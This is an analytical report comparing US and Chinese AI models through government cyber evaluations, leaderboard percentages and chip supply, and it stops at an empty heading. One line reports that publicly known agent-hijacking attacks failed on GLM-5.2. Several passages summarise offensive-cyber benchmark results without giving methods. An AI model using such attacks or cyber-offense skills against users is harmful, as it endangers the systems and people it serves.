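The test scores give little evidence that Chinese models closed the gap by two months in two months. V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 both took the same eight benchmarks. On seven of them, their scores were within about two points of each other, with GLM-5.2 slightly lower on PortBench, at 41.7%. GLM-5.2 was clearly higher only on CTF-Archive-Diamond, at 39.3% to 32%. CAISI had also dropped ARC-AGI-2, which had made up a whole domain and on which V4 Pro had done badly, and added ExploitBench, a cyber test. These changes may explain part of the fall from eight months to six. Six months does agree with the average gap in Epoch AI's data for January to August 2026.

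CAISI also disagreed with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, about the model's coding ability. Z.ai placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker on PortBench than Opus 4.6, which is older than both.

### Cyber tests in both countries

Both governments test cyber ability more often than any other area, because a model that can break into computer systems is a security risk whoever made it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, in cyber ability. That is a lag of four months, compared with six for GLM-5.2's abilities overall.

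UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) is the source of the widely reported four-to-seven-month lag for open-weight models. Both open-weight models it names, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, are Chinese, and the closed models it matched them with are American, so the range is also an estimate of the gap between the two countries, though only on cyber tasks.

The range of four to seven months describes GLM-5.2, and its two ends come from two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, from problems for people with little security experience to problems for experts with more than ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were both four months older, and V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The second test was a simulated company network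 called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps to get through and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on it as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro's lag on the network was more than seven months, because it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when it was new.

UK AISI treats the network result as the weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. A model may also stop partway because it lacks security skill or loses track of a long plan, and the test doesn't show which. In *Import AI 465*, Clark takes the longer lag on the network as a sign that open-weight models can look strong but generalise less well than closed ones. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the 2025 results on software tasks suggest the same thing.

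The institute's estimate of the gap fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months. Both estimates come from its own tests, so they are better evidence of a narrowing gap than a comparison between different organisations' figures. The 2025 estimate is based on internal evaluations of models released between January and September of that year. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave an earlier figure of 4–8 months, but that figure came from external data and is not a separate government measurement.

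A week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the two governments published a joint test of it, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in browser software into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Kimi K3 did not reach the benchmark's most serious level on any of the 41 flaws, while the best American models reached it on an average of 20. In the 32-step network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and the best American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest American models.

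Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, which scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11. But the joint assessment doesn't give a lag in months, and the six-month figure now associated with it is a commentator's interpretation, not a finding of either government. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* says only that the results fit the earlier British range of four to seven months, and suggests distillation as one reason a model so strong in other areas did poorly on cyber tasks.

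The gap of 44 percentage points is wide partly because the best American models had just improved very quickly, so it doesn't necessarily mean a lag of more than a few months. Weeks earlier, in the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI had reported ExploitBench scores of 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Opus 4.8. Kimi K3 trails GPT-5.5, which came out in April, by about nine points. The two sets of scores are not perfectly comparable, since GLM-5.2 went from 21% in one report to 24% in the other. If they are close enough, Kimi K3 was still slightly behind a public American model nearly three months older, so its lag on this test was at least that long, but could be longer. The announcement doesn't name the "most cyber-capable" American models, so the gap to them can't be converted into months.

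Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (September 2026) that CAISI had found Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote that one could no longer assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Its evidence was an American developer's finding that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which had been announced five months earlier.

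Five months is within the range the British institute gave in July, so this is weak evidence that the lag has suddenly fallen. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cyber version of the Epoch index and put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The committees have a stronger case about the danger, because Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too risky for general release and now anyone could download something similar. Even a constant lag offers less protection as the abilities of frontier models become more dangerous.

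The most recent British result also suggests a steady lag. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network. Mythos 5 dates from June 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro about four months later, in October, and its weights about five months later, in November. UK AISI concludes that the gap "has broadly held" since July.

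### Objections to the tests

CAISI's position in the government and the way its results were announced give reason to doubt its neutrality. It is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers the chip controls, so the same department runs the policy and publishes some of the main evidence on its effects. When CAISI released its first DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous.

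The scores themselves look less partisan. CAISI reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than its closest American competitor on most tests, and that publicly known attacks designed to hijack AI agents never worked on GLM-5.2. Like CAISI, the British institute placed GLM-5.2 close to Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks, although it works for a different government and used its own tasks. The two bodies cooperate, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were fully independent, but Epoch AI's index also places V4 Pro close to GPT-5. Any bias at CAISI has not moved its main results far from other evaluators' results.

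Because PortBench is secret, outsiders cannot check it for mistakes or judge whether its tasks happen to suit American models. Any held-out test has this weakness, since secrecy keeps the questions out of training data. CAISI has promised a detailed description of PortBench. V4 Pro also did worse than GPT-5.5 on two other tests, trailing by more than 30 points on both ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond. The ARC Prize Foundation, a separate organisation, made ARC-AGI-2. CTF-Archive-Diamond is public, so anyone with enough chips could download V4 Pro and repeat that part of the evaluation.

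A tester could also run many benchmarks and report only the ones on which Chinese models do badly. CAISI says that it committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results. That rules out choosing benchmarks by their results, but a tester could still choose ones that were expected to be hard for Chinese models. Committing in advance also does not make one weighting of the domains more correct than another, or make the lags from different reports comparable, since the set of benchmarks changed between the reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

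The measured gap depends partly on how the tests were run. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers with the developers' recommended settings, and for mathematics it used a prompt that Z.ai supplied. Without that prompt, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower, a bigger difference than that between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on any of the three contests. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. For cyber tests, both governments switched off system-level safeguards on the American models to measure the models' full capabilities. Ordinary customers use versions that block some of this work, so the gap in what the public can do with American and Chinese models is smaller than the test results suggest.

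The joint assessment of Kimi K3 rests on the least evidence of all. Its overall cyber score for the model came from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' scores drew on more tasks of more kinds. UK AISI and CAISI acknowledge this, call the results preliminary and give Kimi K3 a wider margin of error. They say the way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run. The network test result supports the score, but two cyber tests do not measure how far Kimi K3 was behind in anything else.

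CAISI's cost comparisons are also narrow. In 2025, CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. For V4 Pro, CAISI excluded American models that did much worse on public benchmarks or cost much more per token (the unit of text by which developers bill), which left only GPT-5.4 mini. It then compared costs on seven of the nine benchmarks, counting only tasks that both models had solved. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven, and the results ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. UK AISI instead compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, whose performance V4 Pro had matched on short cyber tasks. It found that V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. CAISI's comparison suits a buyer looking for the cheapest adequate American model, but it doesn't show that Chinese models have only a small price advantage over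 American ones in general.

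## Percentage gaps on public leaderboards

Press reports usually give the gap as a percentage instead of a number of months. Stanford University's yearly AI Index reported a gap of 2.7% in 2026, which led to headlines such as Rogelberg's *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (2026). Bloomberg's research arm put the gap at 6% in June and near 3% by October. Later that month, the testing company Artificial Analysis replaced some of the tests in its index, and the gap on that index went from 3 points to 12 overnight, although no model had changed. In Epoch AI's data, the lag stayed between four and eight months from January to August. The percentages vary because each depends on how its scale is built.

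### Stanford's 2.7%

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares the two countries using Arena, a website where visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores that work like chess ratings. In the report's March 2026 figures, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score, 1,503, and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had the best Chinese score, 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the Chinese model's score.

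That division has no useful meaning, because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary and only differences between scores predict votes. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the percentage gap to 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would increase it to 8.4%, without changing any prediction. The percentage also depends slightly on which score is the divisor. Stanford HAI gives the 49-point gap between the best closed and the best open-weight model as 3.3% in one place and 3.4% in another, which are the results of dividing by the higher and the lower score.

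A difference in points, *d*, does convert into something that users would notice, the share of votes that the stronger model should win:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a 39-point gap, this gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.0975)), or about 56%. Claude Opus 4.6 should therefore get about 56 of every 100 votes between it and Dola-Seed. That lead is modest, but clearer than it looks when expressed as 2.7%.

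The same formula works for earlier years. Voronoi's *Comparing U.S. vs. Chinese AI Model Performance*, which uses data from the 2025 AI Index, puts the American lead at 103 points in January 2024 and 23 in February 2025.

| Date | Edition of the AI Index | American lead in points | Expected American win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2025 | 103 | 64% |
| February 2025 | 2025 | 23 | 53% |
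| February 2025 | 2026 | 5 | 51% |
| March 2026 | 2026 | 39 | 56% |

The two editions give different scores for February 2025. The Decoder's *AI Index 2025 documents continued growth in AI capabilities and adoption* shows the 2025 edition's scores as 1,385 and 1,362, while the 2026 edition has 1,405 for OpenAI's o1 and 1,400 for DeepSeek-R1. The later edition used scores exported in March 2026 with "style control" switched on, an adjustment for the length and layout of answers. A change like this could easily move a gap by 18 points, which is the difference between the two editions' gaps.

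Whichever figure is right for February 2025, the American lead grew over the following year, but Stanford HAI's wording hardly changed. The web page for the 2025 edition of *Technical Performance* had the heading "The gap between Chinese and US models closes", and the 2026 edition calls the gap "effectively closed". That is a poor description of the trend between the two editions, though it is defensible as a description of user preference since 2023. In March 2026, the four leading American companies were themselves spread over 22 points, and ByteDance was only 17 points behind OpenAI.

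The percentage also doesn't measure how many months Chinese models trail by, but Stanford's scores allow a rough estimate. The best American score rose by 98 points in the 13 months from February 2025 to March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that rate, the 39-point gap (2.7%) corresponds to about five months. This estimate relies on only two dates, but it is close to the average lag of about six months in Epoch AI's data for January to August 2026.

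Some press coverage made the fall look steeper by mixing two kinds of number. The Next Web (2026) wrote that the gap had collapsed to 2.7%, from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The older figures are differences in test scores on major benchmarks, while the newer one is a ratio of Arena scores, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show how far the gap fell.

Arena is also limited as a measure of capability because voters see only answers to their own questions, and if both models answer well, the vote depends on tone, layout or luck. Companies can also adapt to the site. In a 2025 analysis cited by Stanford HAI, Singh and colleagues argue that developers who can try out or swap model variants outside the public record may distort the ranking. They also found that extra Arena data helped models do better on tests derived from Arena.

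### Bloomberg Intelligence's 6% and 3%

According to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year. Two Chinese models had entered the top ranks of LiveBench, a benchmark that uses questions with checkable answers and regularly replaces the questions to keep them out of training data. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the gap had fallen to around 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

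LiveBench scores run from 0 to 100 and have a real zero, so a percentage gap makes more sense here than on Arena. But once the best models get most questions right, their scores have little room to rise, so weaker models catch up in points even if they trail by as much time as before.

Suppose the best American model's score on some test rises as in the table below, and Chinese models reach each American score exactly six months later.

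| Date | Best American score | Best Chinese score | Gap in points | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, year 1 | 75% | 50% | 25 | 6 months |
| July, year 1 | 90% | 75% | 15 | 6 months |
| January, year 2 | 96% | 90% | 6 | 6 months |
| July, year 2 | 98% | 96% | 2 | 6 months |

The gap falls from 25 points to 2 even though China does not catch up at all. A journalist who saw only the fourth column would report that China had almost caught up. The ceiling can also be lower than 100%, because tests contain mistakes and a model that answers a faulty question correctly may still lose the point. Stanford HAI reports a review that found invalid questions in nine widely used benchmarks, ranging from 2% of the questions in one to 42% in another.

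Test makers replace their tests when top models score near the maximum. When Artificial Analysis updated its index in January 2026, it dropped three tests that the top models had largely mastered, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. On a very hard test, all models score close to zero at first, so the gap again looks small. The gap widens as the leaders begin to solve the test and shrinks as the others follow.

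It is hard to say how much of the fall in Bloomberg's gap from 15% to 3% comes from a ceiling on scores, because the press accounts don't give the scores behind the percentages. Some of the fall is probably real progress, since the UK AI Security Institute also found a shorter lag in 2026 than in 2025, though only on cyber tasks. Timing also narrowed the gap, because the 3% figure came just after a strong Chinese release.

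In the same China Daily article, Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of an AI research institute at Tsinghua University, estimates that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and that the gap then narrowed to two or three months. His figure of two or three months is one expert's judgement and is shorter than most of the measured lags. Yu Xiaohui, the former president of a Chinese government research academy, considers Chinese models broadly comparable in basic capabilities but still weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use. In October, the measured gap grew when a leaderboard added harder tests of those skills, as we would expect if Yu is right.

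### How a change of tests quadrupled the gap

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of several tests, most of which the company runs itself. The gap on it was small during most of 2026. In April, the best open-weight models, which were Chinese, scored 54 to GPT-5.5's 60 (Artificial Analysis, *Recent open weights model launches*, 2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 23 October and ranked fourth with a score of 55 (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 53 (송, 2026). *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) called the release historic and said the Chinese model had dethroned OpenAI's.

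Four days later Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of the index. Kimi K3.1 Pro now scored 46 and GPT-6 Astra 57, so the Chinese model went from two points ahead of the American one to eleven behind. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was first with 58. Kimi K3.1 Pro's gap to the leader grew from about 5% of the leader's score to 21%.

Version 5 of the index gives a quarter of the weight each to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. By another count, agentic tasks make up about 60% of the weight. Artificial Analysis also removed three tests, including GDPval-AA, a set of work tasks on which Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 had beaten Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Tests with private questions or answers now make up 60% of the index, more than in any earlier version.

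Kimi K3.1 Pro's results on five of the nine tests vary widely. Its FrontierCode score comes from figures published in December, and the others are from the October launch.

| Test | Task | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Best American score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding and other work in a command-line window | 67% | Below 67% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | 45% | 72% |
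| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software that its maintainers would accept | 25% | 46% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research work on a computer | 34% | 63% |
| HLE-Diamond | Expert questions on many subjects | 37% | 68% |

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than any other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which was also in the old index, but it was far behind on the new or revised tests. Claude Opus 5.5 beat it by 31 points on HLE-Diamond and by 25 on Terminal-Bench-Science. Those two tests, weighted at 10% and 15%, account for about seven of the twelve points between the models.

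CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro showed a similar pattern, and tuning models to familiar tests may partly explain both results. But the gap on HLE-Diamond, a question-and-answer test, suggests that Chinese models also lack some knowledge or reasoning ability that the older mix of tests gave less weight.

By November the gap had widened further. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, released M4 in early December. M4 scored 47, according to 凤凰网's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026), level with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score had risen by a point. The best Chinese models were therefore 18 points, or 28%, behind.

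M4 also shows how quickly a large gap in points can shrink. MiniMax's previous model scored less than 1% on Terminal-Bench-Science, while M4 scored 43%, nine points more than Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored when the new index appeared less than six weeks earlier. MiniMax's head of developer relations said the next version would come closer to Claude Opus 5.5 but did not promise it would win.

Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. Kimi K3 scored 57 at its launch in July, but Artificial Analysis' later page *Kimi K3 (Max)* lists it at 44. Comparing July's 57 with December's 47 would wrongly suggest that the best Chinese models had become worse.

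### The same models in months

Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, introduced with version 5, puts older and newer models on one continuous scale. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses this index to calculate each open-weight model's lag, counting the days between its release and that of the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score.

On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model with 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so the lag was 93 days. The lag was 64 days if measured to 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights, and 52 days if measured to 23 October, when customers could first use the model.

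A gap of 28% on one index is thus a lag of three months on another index from the same company. In September, a much smaller gap in points came with a longer lag. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* described a report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. The report put the best open-weight model three points behind the leader on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use, and open models in general about 4.4 months behind on the length of task that models can complete. (Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.) There is therefore no fixed rate for converting points into months. Because the two lags come from different data, we can't conclude from them that Chinese models caught up by six weeks between September and December.

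Three months is at the short end of the estimates of how far Kimi K3.1 Pro trails American models. In the British institute's cyber tests, it matched a model four months older. Like the earlier Kimi K3, it trails by less on a scale from Artificial Analysis, which gives extra weight to agent work and coding.

### Developers' own scores

Many published benchmark scores come from the models' own developers. *Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the AI safety research programme SPAR, compared 194 of these scores with independent results for the same model and benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6).

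American and Chinese developers did not differ significantly in how much they exaggerated their scores. If they exaggerated equally, a difference as large as the one SPAR found would still turn up by chance about 29% of the time. A sample of 194 pairs could miss a modest difference, but the result does not support the common suspicion that Chinese companies are especially unreliable. The exaggeration should mostly cancel out when both countries' scores come from developers. But when a Chinese company's own score is compared with an independent score for an American model, an error of five points could hide the whole gap.

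Averages also hide cases of honest reporting. Moonshot published a score of 65.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Artificial Analysis measured 67.2%, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Selective reporting, as with DeepSeek V4 Pro, can mislead even when every score is accurate. If a model has been tuned to the questions on a public test, an independent tester who repeats the test will get the same high score.

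SPAR also measured the gap between the countries in three ways, using the same 447 models, and got results from 1.4% to 6.8%. That range is as wide as most of the changes that made headlines in 2026, so a fall from 6% to 3% means little unless both figures come from the same tests and the same formula.

### Preference, usefulness and price

Leaderboards are better suited to helping buyers choose a model. Arena measures which answers people like, and a model with a 44% chance of winning against the best one may be good enough for a company that wants a customer chatbot. The tests in the Artificial Analysis index resemble paid work, such as preparing business documents or repairing software, so an employer can learn more about a model's usefulness from them than from a physics exam.

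The index also records what each model costs to run. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in July that Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task. That was about half as much as Claude Opus 4.8 ($1.80), which had a comparable score, and slightly less than GPT-5.6 Sol ($1.04), which scored higher. GLM-5.2 ($0.32) and DeepSeek V4 Pro ($0.04) cost less than Kimi K3 but scored lower.

| Model | Country | Score | Cost per task |
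|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | United States | 65 | $26.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | United States | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | United States | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | United States | 55 | $1.27 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 47 | $3.68 |
| MiniMax-M4 | China | 47 | $1.74 |

Both Chinese models are far cheaper than Anthropic's, but GPT-6.1 Sol scores eight points higher than both and costs less. Chinese models therefore have a price advantage over only some American companies, at least near the frontier.

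The ranking also compares most models at their most expensive settings. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 with no limit on how long it works on each problem, and 35 at its lowest setting, which costs $0.98 per task. That 23-point difference is larger than the 18-point gap between the best American and Chinese models. For customers who cannot pay for the highest setting, the gap differs from the one in the headlines.

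Price helps explain why Chinese models are popular even where they are weaker. Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) reported in August that American systems were still more capable but Chinese companies were winning customers around the world with lower prices. On OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most used model in the 30 days to 7 October, according to China Daily. It processed about 85 trillion tokens. The model's October version scored 32 points when Artificial Analysis tested it on the new index three weeks later, which was 26 points behind the leader.

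## Computing power, overseas chips and distillation

The chip controls restrict hardware, so they can lengthen the lag only by reducing the compute that Chinese developers have. Those developers have roughly a tenth as much compute as their American rivals on several measures, yet their models trail by only about six months. Better methods explain part of this, as does access to American technology through smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and the answers of American models.

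### How many chips each country has

Analysts usually count chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the number an H100 can perform, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

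Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The estimate relies on customs records, which are useful because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reported that the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China had 18% of the chips but only 10% of the compute, so its average chip was about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

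ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* splits the Chinese total by source. (ChinaTalk is a newsletter on China and technology.)

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
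| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents is about 14% of the 20 million that Epoch AI estimates for the whole world. Without the rented chips, which are outside China, it falls to 1.8 million, or 9%. That is close to the customs estimate of 10%, but ChinaTalk took many of its figures from Epoch AI, so the two are not independent. A second ChinaTalk article instead added up how much compute China's AI services and training runs need, and also arrived at 2.8 million. The article warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

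A single American company has nearly as much compute as all of China. OpenAI had access to 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, up from 103,000 in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

The controls are only part of the reason for this difference. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* points out that Chinese developers, start-ups in particular, also have less money. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Even without the controls, Chinese companies would probably have bought fewer chips than American ones.

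H100-equivalents also measure only peak arithmetic. The H20, the weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, has about 15% of the arithmetic power of the H200, so China's 1.5 million H20s count as only 224,000 H100s. But the H20 moves data to and from its memory very quickly, which matters a lot when a model is answering users. According to ChinaTalk, it may be better than an H100 for that work. H100-equivalents therefore understate China's capacity to serve models, even if they are a fair measure for training.

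### Huawei's output

Huawei supplies more than three-quarters of the compute in ChinaTalk's domestic total. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful, so its output would amount to 23 million H100-equivalents, compared with 880,000 for Huawei. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia, and at most 6% within Epoch AI's ranges.

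The Ascend 950, Huawei's best chip in 2026, performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The gap in practice is probably larger, because Huawei's less mature software leaves more of each chip idle. Huawei partly compensates by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips at high speed, compared with 72 in Nvidia's equivalent.

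Memory currently limits Huawei's production more than anything else. Without high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked in layers beside the processor, an AI chip spends much of its time waiting for data. Chinese factories make little of it. Epoch AI thinks half of the 1.5 million Ascend chips expected in 2026 will use a slower kind of memory, about 510,000 will use foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and only about 240,000 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

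Some of China's "domestic" compute also depends on foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, found a processor made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. The 910C accounts for about 499,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's domestic total. If every 910C contained these foreign parts, the other Chinese chips would supply only about a seventh of the compute China can use.

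Few developers had trained important models on Chinese chips by 2025. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counted only two such models among those developed exclusively in China. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

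### The compute behind individual models

A country's total stock of chips is little guide to any one model. Epoch AI also estimates how many arithmetic operations were used to train particular models. The table lists some of these estimates with the models' ECI scores.

| Model | Country | Release | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | Epoch AI's confidence | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | United States | March 2023 | 21 | Likely | 125.76 |
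| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 | Confident | 139.33 |
| Grok 3 | United States | February 2025 | 350 | Likely | 138.74 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | United States | February 2025 | 33 | Likely | 141.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | China | May 2025 | 4.0 | Confident | 141.75 |
| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 500 | Speculative | 147.42 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 66 | Speculative | 150.00 |
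| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 | Likely | 145.05 |

GPT-5 appears to have taken about 16 times as much compute to train as Kimi K2 Thinking. The Kimi figure is fairly solid, because Moonshot published the model's weights and outsiders can estimate compute from a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. OpenAI publishes neither number for GPT-5. If the GPT-5 estimate is off by a factor of three in either direction, the ratio could be anywhere from 5 to 47. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max appears to have taken more compute than Kimi K2 Thinking, though Epoch AI's speculative estimate is still less than a quarter of GPT-5's.

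An H100 working at 40% of its peak performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that rate, roughly 2,000 H100s could train Kimi K2 Thinking in two months, and training GPT-5 in the same time would take about 32,000. China has enough chips for many runs of either size, but they are spread across many companies and most are in use for other work.

More training compute doesn't reliably produce a better model. Grok 3 used nearly 90 times as much compute as DeepSeek-R1, which came out a month earlier, and scored slightly lower. Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, so a better comparison is between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the updated DeepSeek-R1, which came out three months later and scored almost the same with about an eighth of the compute.

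### Why so large a difference costs only months

Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. Kimi K2 Thinking, released 32 months after GPT-4, used a fifth of the compute and scored 19 points higher. A developer with little compute can therefore wait for methods to improve and then build what a developer with more compute built earlier.

But waiting alone would take too long. A developer with a sixteenth of GPT-5's compute needs four doublings of "effective compute", the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, to catch up. If each doubling took six months, the lag would be two years. The US government's testers found that DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5 after about eight months, which allows only two months per doubling. DeepSeek may have used a much larger training run than Moonshot did for Kimi K2 Thinking, which would account for some of the doublings.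 Even so, eight months is short enough to suggest that being second helps in other ways.

A follower can catch up with less computing power partly because the leader has already shown what works. The follower can skip many of the experiments that failed, and it knows that the effort will probably pay off. DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, and Epoch AI's speculative guess is that o1 took ten times as much compute as R1. Similarly, in biology, a small academic team with limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, within seven months of its release.

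The same Epoch AI essay argues that copying has limits. A new training run may take three months, and the leader keeps advancing during that time. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so they evidently can't rely on copying known methods alone. American companies also learn from Chinese papers and open-weight models.

Some of the efficiency comes from Chinese developers' own work. DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it writes an answer, and GRPO, a method of training by trial and error that needs less compute. Epoch AI doubts the common claim that scarcity has made Chinese developers more inventive, because many of the largest advances, including reasoning models and the transformer design behind modern language models, came from Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute.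 Testing whether a new method works at a large scale also takes a lot of compute. American companies can also pay more. Junior researchers earn around twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

The gap in total compute also overstates the gap in research compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving its roughly one billion users. Serving users earns money but doesn't directly raise the next model's benchmark scores. A Chinese company with fewer users can put a larger share of its smaller supply of compute into research.

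Chip shortages may therefore limit how many customers a company can serve more than they lower its benchmark scores. Publishing a model's weights lets other companies serve it, but mostly on American hardware. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, says in its *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that Kimi K3 is too large for an ordinary computer and needs advanced data-center chips, almost all of which come from American companies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* found that Western chips also generated most of the output of DeepSeek's models.

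### Chips bought legally

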